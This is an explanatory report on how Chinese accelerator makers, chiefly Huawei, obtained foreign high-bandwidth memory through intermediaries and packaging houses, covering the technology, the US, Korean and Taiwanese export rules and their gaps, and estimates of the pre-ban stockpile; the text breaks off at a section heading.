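# How Chinese accelerator makers obtain foreign high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging through intermediaries

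## What are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and why does an AI accelerator need both?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and the Chinese telecoms and electronics company Huawei designs a rival line called Ascend. A leading accelerator combines a logic die, which does the computing, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and feeds it to the logic die very fast. A specialised manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the two in one package.

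Chinese designers can have logic dies made in China, though on older technology than Nvidia uses. HBM is harder to get because three companies outside China make nearly all of it, and since December 2024 US rules have barred the sale of most HBM to China. Foreign HBM reportedly kept reaching China through distributors, chip design firms and packaging houses (companies that assemble and test chips made by others), often already attached to another chip. The way an accelerator is assembled explains why so many companies handle the memory before it reaches a finished product.

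### Inside the package

Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, sits in separate chips on a circuit board and exchanges data with the processor over fairly narrow channels. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same DRAM, but the manufacturer thins the dies to tens of micrometres and stacks them, commonly eight or twelve high. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias run through the stack, and a base die at the bottom passes data between the memory layers and the processor. The finished stack is roughly a centimetre across.

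A memory stack has more than a thousand data connections, too many and too fine for a circuit board. The logic die and the stacks therefore sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that carries dense copper wiring and does no computing. Because the distances are so short, data can cross on thousands of parallel paths at low power. The interposer sits on a substrate, a small multilayer board that brings in power and spreads the fine connections out to a spacing that a server's circuit board can use.

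TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, calls its version of this process CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is the order of assembly. Machines first bond the logic dies and HBM stacks to a wafer of interposers, then cut the wafer up and mount each piece on its substrate. Other companies offer similar processes.

The interposer also limits how much silicon one accelerator can hold. The research group Epoch AI (2026) puts the largest possible single logic die at about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power place several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Compared with the largest single die, TSMC plans packages 5.5 times as large in 2026 and 14 times as large in 2028.

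Larger packages have more to lose from a single failed joint, which may ruin all the good memory on the interposer. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, while AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on US export policy, assumes 70%. Each working accelerator with eight stacks would therefore use up ten stacks at the 80% rate and more than eleven at 70%. Any estimate of how many accelerators a given quantity of memory can supply depends on this rate, which outsiders can only guess.

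### Why bandwidth sets the pace

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read its memory. In 1994 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" to describe how processors were getting faster much more quickly than memory. This gap severely limits language models because of how they produce text.

A model consists of billions of numbers, its weights. It generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every new token the processor has to read the weights out of memory again. Take a model with 64 billion weights of two bytes each, 128 GB in all. That would just fill the memory of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which reads at 3.2 TB/s according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. One full read takes:

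128 GB ÷ 3,200 GB/s = 0.04 seconds

A single user therefore gets at most 25 tokens a second. At 1.6 TB/s, the same read takes 0.08 seconds and the limit drops to 12.5 tokens a second, and a faster logic die would not raise either limit.

Generating each token takes 128 billion operations, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The 910C is rated at 800 trillion operations a second at this precision, so the arithmetic takes 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 40 milliseconds to read the weights. With one user, the logic die would be idle more than 99% of the time.

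Operators partly get around this by serving many users at once, so that one read of the weights produces a token for each user. On these figures, keeping the logic die fully busy would take about 250 simultaneous requests. In practice, memory is still a constraint, because each request has its own running record of the conversation (the KV cache), which takes up space and which the chip must also read. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces both the reading and the arithmetic.

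Engineers call the processing of a prompt "prefill" and the token-by-token generation of a response "decode". In prefill, the chip handles all the prompt's tokens in one pass over the weights. For a 2,000-token prompt, the example above needs 320 milliseconds for arithmetic and still only 40 milliseconds to read the weights. Halving the memory bandwidth would raise the reading time to 80 milliseconds, which is well below the arithmetic time. A chip with slow memory can therefore do prefill well but decode badly, and Huawei has built its current product line around that difference.

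### Generations and makers

SK Hynix of South Korea, working with the American chip designer AMD, produced the first HBM chip in December 2013. AMD used HBM in a graphics processor for video games in 2015, and Nvidia announced its first data-centre processor with HBM in 2016. Each later generation has moved more data per stack, because its connections run faster or, with HBM4, because it has twice as many. The figures below are typical of each generation, but individual products vary.

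| Generation | Data connections per stack | Speed per connection | Bandwidth per stack | Usual capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2–2.4 Gb/s | 256–307 GB/s | 4–8 GB |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2–3.6 Gb/s | 410–460 GB/s | 8–16 GB |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 16–24 GB |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2–9.8 Gb/s | about 1.2 TB/s | 24–36 GB |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s or more | 2 TB/s or more | 36–48 GB |

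Bandwidth per stack is the number of connections times the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. An HBM2E stack running at 3.2 Gb/s per connection provides 410 GB/s. Eight such stacks provide about 3.3 TB/s, close to the 910C's rated figure, so the published specification alone suggests that the chip uses HBM2E.

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron account for 97% of the silicon wafers that go into HBM, by AI Frontiers' count. Chinese makers, chiefly CXMT, have only begun to produce it in quantity. HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, according to the same commentary. Stacks are also small for their value. At $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI uses as a very conservative price, a 16 GB stack is worth $240.

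### What each Ascend chip carries

Huawei's chips differ in how much memory they need and, more importantly for anyone trying to supply them, in which generation.

| Model | Availability | Memory | Bandwidth | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | Before 2025 | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s, at the 910C's rate per stack | 4 |
| 910C | 2025 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 8 |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Possibly none |
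| 950DT | Planned for late 2026 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 4 |
| 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 8, if 36 GB each |

The 910B replaced an earlier Ascend 910. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the technical documents for both chips and found that the 910B has a newer type of memory, with more capacity and bandwidth. The 910B's 64 GB of memory corresponds to four 16 GB stacks. The 910C has twice as much, in eight stacks around two logic dies.

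In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced that the company would split its 2026 Ascend line into two chips. Both would use the same Ascend 950 die, but each would be packaged with a different type of Huawei's own memory. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for decode and training.

Xu described the 950PR's memory as a "low-cost HBM", but Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM, and Epoch AI judges the part to be closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. The specification fits that reading, since 128 GB would take eight standard 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, which should deliver 3.2 TB/s, twice what the 950PR offers. However, the photograph is unconfirmed, and a custom HBM design could also account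 for the numbers. If the 950PR doesn't use HBM, it needs no Korean stacks, and its production can't be used to estimate how many reached China.

The first card built on the 950PR has less memory than was specified in the roadmap. The market research firm TrendForce, citing Chinese press reports, lists 112 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s. Both numbers are exactly seven-eighths of the roadmap figures, which would be consistent with Huawei shipping the card with one of eight memory units missing or switched off.

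There is much less doubt about the 950DT's memory. Its four stacks deliver 4 TB/s in total, or 1 TB/s each, the same rate per stack as Nvidia's Blackwell. That is faster than HBM2E can run and slightly faster than HBM3 usually does. Xu announced 144 GB of memory, but Huawei now also lists a server with eight 950DTs and 768 GB in total, or 96 GB a chip. Epoch AI attributes the smaller capacity to shorter stacks, with eight layers instead of twelve. The capacities fit this explanation, since 24 GB per stack over eight layers and 36 GB over twelve both come to 3 GB a layer. Epoch AI rejected the possibility that the smaller version is a 144 GB chip with one bad stack, because losing one stack of four would leave 108 GB and cut the bandwidth to 3 TB/s.

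As a result, foreign HBM stacks are not interchangeable. A 16 GB stack of HBM2E suits a 910C but won't work in a 950DT, which needs at least 24 GB in each of its four positions and more than twice the speed. A trader with a stock of HBM2E can therefore help Huawei make more 910Cs, but not newer chips.

The Ascend 960 is a bigger step up. Xu said in 2025 that it would double the 950's memory and bandwidth and arrive at the end of 2027. A year later, ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), a Russian trade article, reported that Huawei had moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027, with 288 GB at 9.6 TB/s. That is twice the 950's memory and 2.4 times its bandwidth. Eight 36 GB stacks at full HBM3E speed would provide exactly that capacity and bandwidth. A companion chip for prefill, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter with 192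 GB at 2.4 TB/s. Huawei says it will design the memory itself, but whoever makes it will have to match what was until recently the Korean companies' best product.

### Where intermediaries come in

The memory and the logic die are made separately and joined only at packaging, which a third company can do in a third place. SK Hynix makes HBM at Icheon in South Korea. The logic die may come from TSMC in Taiwan or from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Many of the logic dies for Huawei's 910C reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 relies much more on SMIC. For packaging, Nvidia relies on TSMC's CoWoS. Huawei is barred from using CoWoS, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) notes, and has to find its packaging elsewhere. China has experienced packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian.

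A stack can therefore change hands several times before it becomes part of an accelerator. The memory maker may sell it to a distributor, which resells it. A design firm may also buy it for a client. Such firms take the client's specification, order the logic dies from a factory, buy the memory and book the packaging, so the memory order may not name the company that will use the chip. The packaging house then receives dies and stacks that belong to other companies. Two or three in every ten packages fail and are scrapped, so an outsider would struggle to reconcile the memory that went in with the chips that came out.

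After packaging, HBM crosses the border as part of a co-packaged chip, which combines the memory with a processor. US rules treat that chip differently from a loose HBM stack. A memory maker in Korea can know whom it invoiced and still not know which country its product ended up in, or on what kind of chip.

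## What do the US rules forbid, and what do they leave open?

The United States began restricting sales of AI processors to China in October 2022, but for two more years the limits did not cover memory sold on its own. A Chinese designer that was not under separate sanctions could order HBM from Korea and pair it with a processor made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, ended this with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS reasoned that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, so restricting the memory would slow China's efforts to build its own accelerators.

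BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024, and it took effect the same day. But exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December, which gave Chinese buyers four more weeks to add to their stockpiles.

The rule adds paragraph c, which covers HBM, to entry 3A090 on the US list of controlled goods. Paragraphs a and b already covered AI processors. Whether a shipment needs a licence often depends on which paragraph it falls under.

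### Which memory the rule covers

The rules define controlled HBM by its "memory bandwidth density", a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Any stack above 2 GB/s per square millimetre is controlled, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. BIS chose density over total bandwidth because designers could have got around a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Ordinary memory chips fall below the density limit.

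BIS did not publish the stack areas behind its figures, as The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* notes. A stack is roughly a centimetre across, so 100 square millimetres is a reasonable starting point. The table also shows how large a stack must be to drop to the limit. Its last column uses a second limit, 3.3, which applies to a licence exception.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Density at 100 mm² | Area at which density falls to 2 | Area at which density falls to 3.3 |
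|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256–307 GB/s | 2.6–3.1 | 128–154 mm² | 78–93 mm² |
| HBM2E | 410–460 GB/s | 4.1–4.6 | 205–230 mm² | 124–139 mm² |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 8.2 | 410 mm² | 248 mm² |
| HBM3E | about 1,200 GB/s | 12 | 600 mm² | 364 mm² |

For the slower HBM2 stack, the calculation gives 256 ÷ 100 = 2.56, a little over the limit. For the slower HBM2E stack, it gives 410 ÷ 100 = 4.1, about twice the limit. That stack would have to be more than 14 millimetres on each side to fall outside the controls. The HBM2 estimate is more sensitive to the exact dimensions, but BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

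The control covers loose stacks of HBM2E, as both the arithmetic and BIS's statement show, but the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis has described it as covering only more advanced memory. If SemiAnalysis were right, a Korean supplier could have gone on selling loose HBM2E, the memory that suits Huawei's Ascend 910C, to most Chinese companies throughout 2025 without a licence.

One technical note leaves some room for argument. If a stack comes inside a package, the exporter has to calculate bandwidth density using the area of the package. A plain memory package measuring 15 by 15 millimetres covers 225 square millimetres, so with a single 410 GB/s stack inside, its density would be 1.8 GB/s per square millimetre. Read literally, the note puts that package below the threshold, even though packaging the stack does not change the memory inside. BIS presumably did not intend this, because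 it chose density to prevent workarounds.

Later amendments have not changed the HBM wording. In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the whole entry, with the same threshold and notes, in a correction to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). An April 2026 amendment in the Federal Register changed only some deadlines in a note about processors.

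### How a US rule reaches Korean memory

Samsung and SK Hynix can make a stack in Korea and sell it in Asia without it ever entering the United States. US law still applies to it through what are known as foreign direct product rules. Under BIS's regulations, a foreign-made item can come under US jurisdiction in either of two ways:

- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
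- It comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of such technology, or that has a "major component" which is.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine built with the specified US technology can therefore bring a factory's output under US rules. This covers nearly every modern chip. BIS said, in a part of the December rule about chipmaking equipment, that it could presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one qualifying US tool.

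Whether a sale under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer. The following table applies the December rule to a loose HBM2E stack made in Korea, leaving aside buyers such as Huawei that face their own restrictions.

| Buyer | Does the seller need a licence? | How BIS reviews an application |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
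| Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere | Yes, if the seller knows or has reason to know who the buyer is | Generally denial |
| Non-Chinese company's factory in China | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Non-Chinese company outside China | No, unless the seller knows or has reason to know that the stack is going on to China or a Chinese company | Not applicable |

The last row is the most important for intermediaries. A Korean memory maker can sell to a Taiwanese distributor or design firm without asking BIS, as long as it has no reason to think the memory is bound for China. If the Taiwanese company then sends the loose stack to China, it has to apply for a licence. Resales within China also need a licence, because the rule covers any change of end user inside the country, but US officials are unlikely to inspect a Chinese trader who ignores this requirement.

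Sellers cannot avoid asking questions, because "knowledge" in US export law includes having reason to know. BIS publishes a list of red flags that a seller must resolve before shipping, and the December rule added one for orders where the final owner or user is unclear. BIS gave the example of a distributor with no manufacturing operation that orders chipmaking equipment. It said extra care was especially necessary for goods such as advanced computing products, whose makers would normally know the end user. HBM fits that description because memory makers work closely with the companies that build their stacks into processors, so a large order from a trading company ought to raise questions.

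The shipper must also put the classification 3A090.c on the commercial invoice, so customs officers and later buyers can see that the goods are controlled. But the label no longer applies once a packaging house has built the stack into a processor with a different classification.

### What Huawei's listing adds

Huawei was under tighter restrictions long before the HBM rule. In 2019 the US government added it to the Entity List, a register of companies that need special permission to receive US-controlled goods. In 2020 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign-made products through a provision called footnote 1.

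Footnote 1 has no bandwidth threshold. Under BIS's regulations, it applies to foreign products made with a broad range of US technology or equipment if the supplier knows one of two things:

- The product will go into, or help to make or develop, any part or equipment that Huawei produces, buys or orders.
- Huawei is a party to the transaction, for instance as purchaser, intermediate recipient or end user.

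The provision covers memory of any speed, whether in unfinished wafers or finished chips. It also covers chips that package memory together with a processor, however weak the processor. A packaging house outside China that knowingly assembles HBM into a chip for Huawei therefore can't rely on the more lenient treatment that US rules generally give such co-packaged chips.

The December 2024 rule changed little about direct sales to Huawei, which already required a licence because of footnote 1, but it changed much more about sales through intermediaries. Earlier, a Korean supplier could sell HBM to an unlisted Chinese distributor without a licence if it had no reason to suspect that Huawei was the real customer. If the distributor then resold the HBM to Huawei, it would have broken US rules, but the US could do little to enforce them against a Chinese company. Under the new rule, the Korean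 supplier needs a licence for the first sale, whoever the final customer is. Huawei's suppliers therefore have a reason to place the first buyer outside China, where the need for a licence under the December rule still depends on what the seller knows.

Other Chinese designers face different restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips under a similar foreign-product rule, footnote 4, in October 2023, and it later prepared to add 16 more entities to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore, according to its January 2025 rule. An unlisted designer faces only the general limits on HBM and processors, so it can legally buy chips that Huawei can't, which makes it a more useful intermediary.

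### The exception for HBM

Some sellers can ship HBM to China without applying for a licence if they meet the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. BIS created the exception for companies that use packaging plants in China for less powerful chips.

The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of close partner countries that includes South Korea but not Taiwan, and it can't have a Chinese parent. The memory's bandwidth density must be below 3.3. The company that designed the final chip must buy the memory stacks directly, and the seller must ship them straight to the packaging site, without using a distributor or any other middleman except a freight or customs agent working for that site. The site can't be a plant in China that shares a facility with advanced chip production.

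The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. If the owner is a company from the US or a partner country (for this purpose, Taiwan counts as one), the site must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. If the owner is a Chinese company, the site must return the finished chips to the seller, which must check that they contain as many stacks as it sent before forwarding them to the customer. In general, the finished chip must also fall below the performance limits for AI processors.

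The bandwidth-density ceiling of 3.3, which The Next Platform reported as the limit for HBM exports to China, applies only to sales that meet all these other conditions. On the dimensions assumed above, HBM2 is under the ceiling but HBM2E is not. An HBM2E stack would need an area of at least 124 square millimetres to qualify, about a quarter more than assumed. The exception therefore offers no obvious way to export the memory used in a 910C, and that chip's processor would disqualify that memory anyway.

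The stack-count requirement also looks hard to meet for large packages. If the number of stacks a Chinese-owned site returns differs by more than 1% from the number it was sent, the seller must stop further shipments until it finds out why. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days. Outside estimates put Huawei's packaging losses at 20% to 30%. Losses should be lower for smaller chips with one or two stacks, but the packaging site would still have to account for almost every failed part to stay within 1%. BIS expected to receive about ten discrepancy reports a year.

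BIS also issued a temporary general licence, set to run until 31 December 2026, to give manufacturers time to adjust. It allows qualifying companies to supply HBM for products such as consumer electronics, which can then go to any country, subject to any other rules that apply to them. If the HBM goes into a controlled AI chip, the chip's final user must be neither in China nor part of a Chinese company.

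### When the memory is attached to a processor

The largest opening is in a technical note on co-packaged chips. It has three parts, and each affects what can cross the border.

Paragraph c, the HBM control, does not apply to a chip package that contains both HBM and logic if the package meets the note's conditions. Exporters instead classify the whole package under the rules for processors. A controlled HBM stack can therefore become part of an uncontrolled product without being altered.

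**The "dominant function" must be processing.** This condition keeps an exporter from adding a trivial amount of computing to a package that is really memory. The note sets no numerical test for dominance and doesn't specify whether to compare the parts' silicon area, their cost or the customer's reason for buying the package. A package with a cheap processor and several HBM stacks would be mostly memory by cost, but it could still be a processor by design, because memory normally supports the chip beside it.

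Paragraph c still covers HBM permanently attached to a logic die "designed as a control interface" that includes a physical layer (the circuitry that sends and receives signals). Without this provision, a seller could have argued that the base die in every HBM stack made it a co-packaged chip, and the control would have had almost no effect.

A wide range of weak processors falls between an interface die and a full AI processor, and for these the exporter has to check paragraphs a and b. These paragraphs use total processing performance, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. For most chips below the top limit, they also use performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area in square millimetres of the logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. The limits for chips designed or marketed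 for data centres are as follows.

| Total processing performance | Equivalent speed at 16 bits, in trillions of operations a second | Controlled if performance density is |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | 300 or more | Any value |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 150 to 300 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 100 to 150 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | Below 100 | Never |

Huawei's 910C runs at 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 800 × 16 = 12,800, more than two and a half times the top limit of 4,800. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt from both paragraphs if its score is below 4,800.

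None of these limits depends on how much memory a package contains. Suppose a packaging house combines eight HBM2E stacks with a data-centre processor that runs at 90 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a ninth of the 910C's speed. The package would score 1,440, below every limit in the table, even though it has as many stacks as a 910C. If processing is its dominant function, 3A090 doesn't require a licence to export it to an unlisted Chinese company. Exporting the same eight stacks on their own would require a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

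BIS made this choice deliberately, explaining that its concern was HBM exported as a stand-alone product and that the controls on finished products were "sufficient" to deal with any HBM inside them. That is reasonable if the memory stays in the package, where a slow processor limits its use, but less so if a buyer can remove the stacks and reuse them. Decoy processors are reportedly made for this purpose. They are weak logic dies that carry HBM across a border as part of a permitted chip. Whether such a chip would be lawful depends largely on the undefined phrase "dominant function" and on what the seller knows about the buyer.

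A January 2025 rule made it harder for chip factories and packaging houses to rely on a customer's claims about a processor's performance, but it did not add a memory limit for chips below the thresholds.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) added memory bandwidth to its criteria for powerful chips as part of a relaxation of the rules. It moved from a general policy of denial to case-by-case review for certain commercially available chips going to China, such as Nvidia's H200. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, which is as much as 15 HBM2E stacks would provide. A Chinese company may now have a better chance of getting a licence for a finished American accelerator than for the separate memory it would need to build a slower one itself.

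### Korean and Taiwanese law

The US rule would be easier to enforce if the countries where companies make, trade and package the memory had the same rule, but those countries' laws only partly overlap with it.

South Korea licenses exports of strategic goods under its Foreign Trade Act, using a list that largely follows international agreements. When BIS issued the December rule, the Korean list had no equivalent of the bandwidth-density limit. A separate Korean law is meant to prevent leaks of important industrial technology, including know-how for designing and making advanced DRAM, but a finished HBM stack is an ordinary commercial product. A Korean company that sent loose HBM to an unlisted Chinese buyer could therefore violate US law without violating Korean law.

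Taiwan has moved closer to the US position on specific companies. In June 2025 its International Trade Administration added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted entities, so Taiwanese exporters need a government permit to supply either with strategic high-tech goods. Taiwanese prosecutors can now use domestic law against anyone who knowingly ships such goods to Huawei. But the list covers only named companies, whereas the US HBM rule covers every company in China. A Taiwanese distributor that sells loose stacks to an unlisted Chinese design firm would need a US licence but might not need a Taiwanese permit. US officials then have to rely heavily on the companies' own checks and records, because Taiwanese customs officers may have no matching rule to apply.

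## How much foreign memory did China hold when the ban took effect?

Much of the foreign memory in Huawei's accelerators reached China before the HBM rule applied. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips if every package worked. Most other published figures repeat this estimate. Some of the memory was inside finished chips by 31 December 2024, when sellers had to start complying, so China probably held between 9 and 13 million unused stacks on that day.

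### Months of warning

Chinese buyers had months to prepare for the ban. The Washington think tank CSIS compared the rollout to "attacking without the surprise" in its March 2025 report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. By December 2024 the US government had been signalling HBM controls for nine months, according to AI Frontiers. CSIS reports that someone leaked the plan for a country-wide limit to Bloomberg in August. That same month, TrendForce's *Chinese Tech Giants Reportedly Stockpile Samsung's HBM ahead of Potential U.S. Restrictions* (2024) gave late August as the earliest likely date for the restrictions. BIS did not announce the rule until 2 December, and sellers then had four more weeks before they had to comply.

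Chinese companies had been increasing their HBM purchases since early 2024, well before the leak, according to three unnamed sources in a Reuters report that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried as *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). The buyers included Huawei, the internet companies Baidu and Tencent, satellite manufacturers and a chip design start-up called Haawking. One source said China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

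Most of the demand was for HBM2E, and one source said Huawei was already using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chips. Reuters could not find out which memory the rule would cover, so buyers may have been stocking up on HBM2E without knowing whether they would lose access to it. Reuters gave no total for the stockpile, saying its size was hard to estimate.

### Why Samsung had memory to sell

Of the three big HBM makers, only Samsung had both the spare memory and the willingness to sell large amounts to China. Dawn reported that Micron had held back from selling HBM there since 2023. SK Hynix was concentrating on newer generations for customers such as Nvidia and had sold all of its 2024 output and almost all of its 2025 output.

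Samsung's HBM had gone months without Nvidia's certification, according to *Chinese firms have been stockpiling Samsung's HBM chips for months* (Shaik, 2024). SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that Samsung failed to get into the supply chain for Western accelerators and instead sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. The 910C needed HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best memory available.

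### Where the 13 million figure comes from

SemiAnalysis has published the figure of 13 million stacks at least twice, attributing it first to Huawei and then to China as a whole. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published in April 2025, says Huawei stockpiled that many before any HBM ban. The firm's September article gives the same total for China. It says Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million, including 7 million between the rule's announcement and its enforcement, and the rest came through "other providers and methods of shipment".

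The September wording gives a more plausible account of who owned the memory, because Reuters had named several other buyers. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.

The September article is less clear about timing than the April article, which dates all 13 million stacks to before the ban. The September article also describes Samsung memory reaching China attached to other chips after the ban took effect. If "methods of shipment" includes that trade, some of the 1.6 million stacks that Samsung did not supply directly reached China after the ban and don't belong in the stockpile.

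The numbers are SemiAnalysis's own estimates. The accompanying chart lists only SemiAnalysis as its source, whereas the next chart, on the later trade through Taiwan, also lists company reports. The firm also argues for tighter HBM controls in the same article, and a large stockpile supports its argument that the US gave too much warning. The estimate may still be right, but an outsider can do little more than check whether it fits with other evidence. AI Frontiers and Epoch AI both use SemiAnalysis's 13 million total, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

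### Could Samsung have shipped 7 million stacks in a month?

Seven million stacks in the 29 days between announcement and enforcement would be about 240,000 a day. If Samsung had shipped its other 4.4 million stacks evenly over the first eleven months of 2024, it would have shipped 400,000 a month, and December's shipments would have been more than 17 times that.

A stack takes months to produce, so Samsung could not have made that many after the announcement and would have needed a large stock of finished or nearly finished memory. At eight layers each, 7 million stacks contain 56 million memory dies. If each die covers about 100 square millimetres, a standard wafer holds at most 700, so the order would use at least 80,000 wafers. That is about a third of the 250,000 wafers that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, can process each month for all its products, according to Patel and colleagues.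 Samsung is much bigger and could have built up that much stock over several months, especially with customers in China asking for it.

After giving the one-month figure, the article says that Samsung exported "as much as possible to China in that one quarter", so the 7 million may cover October to December, which would average 2.3 million a month. Epoch AI similarly says that the stockpile was built in "the last few months of 2024", although Reuters' sources described heavy buying from the start of the year.

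The timing of Samsung's shipments doesn't change the size of the stockpile, but it does change how much memory the four-week delay in enforcement let into China. If Samsung shipped all 7 million stacks in December, immediate enforcement could have kept more than half of the stockpile out of China. If it shipped them evenly over the quarter, immediate enforcement would have stopped only about 2.3 million.

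### Two ways to divide the same total

AI Frontiers divides the 13 million differently. It says Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the following month. That makes Samsung the source of the entire stockpile. SemiAnalysis doesn't state how much Samsung sold earlier or how much came from other sources, but both amounts can be calculated by subtraction.

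| Source of the memory | SemiAnalysis | AI Frontiers |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, before the announcement | 4.4 million | 6 million |
| Samsung, between announcement and enforcement | 7 million | 7 million |
| Other suppliers and routes | 1.6 million | None |
| Total | 13 million | 13 million |

The evidence favours SemiAnalysis's split. AI Frontiers says that Huawei uses some stockpiled SK Hynix memory, so Samsung cannot have supplied all 13 million. Researchers have also found SK Hynix parts in finished 910Cs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Most likely, AI Frontiers subtracted 7 million from the 13 million total and attributed the whole remainder to Samsung. Its 6 million figure overlaps with SemiAnalysis's 11.4 million, so the two should not be added together.

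### From stacks to accelerators

Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.625 million chips. SemiAnalysis and AI Frontiers both give this as 1.6 million. The figure assumes that no packages fail, every stack is 16 GB of HBM2E, and Huawei gets all of them. Packaging losses alone lower the total considerably. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, while Epoch AI assumes 80% and AI Frontiers gives 70%.

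| Share of packages that work | 910Cs from all 13 million stacks | 910Cs from Huawei's assumed 10.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.63 million | 1.30 million |
| 80% | 1.30 million | 1.04 million |
| 75% | 1.22 million | 0.98 million |
| 70% | 1.14 million | 0.91 million |

The stockpile would support about 1 million 910Cs after accounting for realistic losses and the memory going to other companies, well below the figure usually cited. Huawei also used some of its memory in the older 910B.

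The 13 million figure also counts all the memory that Chinese companies bought, some of which they may have used before the ban took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. At four stacks each, those chips would contain at least 2 million stacks, and Huawei would have used about 2.5 million if 80% of packages worked. Subtracting 2.5 million leaves 10.5 million, and excluding the 1.6 million stacks that may have arrived after the ban took effect leaves about 9 million. However, if the memory in the 2024 chips came from purchases that SemiAnalysis did not count, all 13 million stacks could still have been unused.

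### A second estimate of Huawei's reserves

Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a full year of its expected production, mostly by buying from Samsung before the December controls.

CSIS does not say how many chips Huawei expected to make, but SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2025 gives a rough conversion. It expected 805,000 Ascend chips, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If the other 152,000 were 910Bs, the finished chips would contain:

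653,000 × 8 + 152,000 × 4 = 5.8 million stacks

If a quarter of packages failed, Huawei would need 7.8 million stacks for the year. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's share at 10.4 million stacks, which would last about 16 months at that rate. This is consistent with "at least a full year".

CSIS also thought Huawei probably had enough memory for its stock of logic dies. Government officials said TSMC had made more than 2 million dies that ended up with Huawei, enough for 1 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Those 910Cs would need 8 million stacks of memory. CSIS based its judgment on the months Huawei had been given to buy the stacks, so this is not a separate count of them.

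CSIS published its estimate a month before SemiAnalysis's April article, which makes it the best available check on the 13 million figure. It is a loose check, since any total of about 8 million stacks or more would be consistent with it. Both organisations also rely on unnamed industry sources, some of whom may be the same people.

### Which purchases were lawful?

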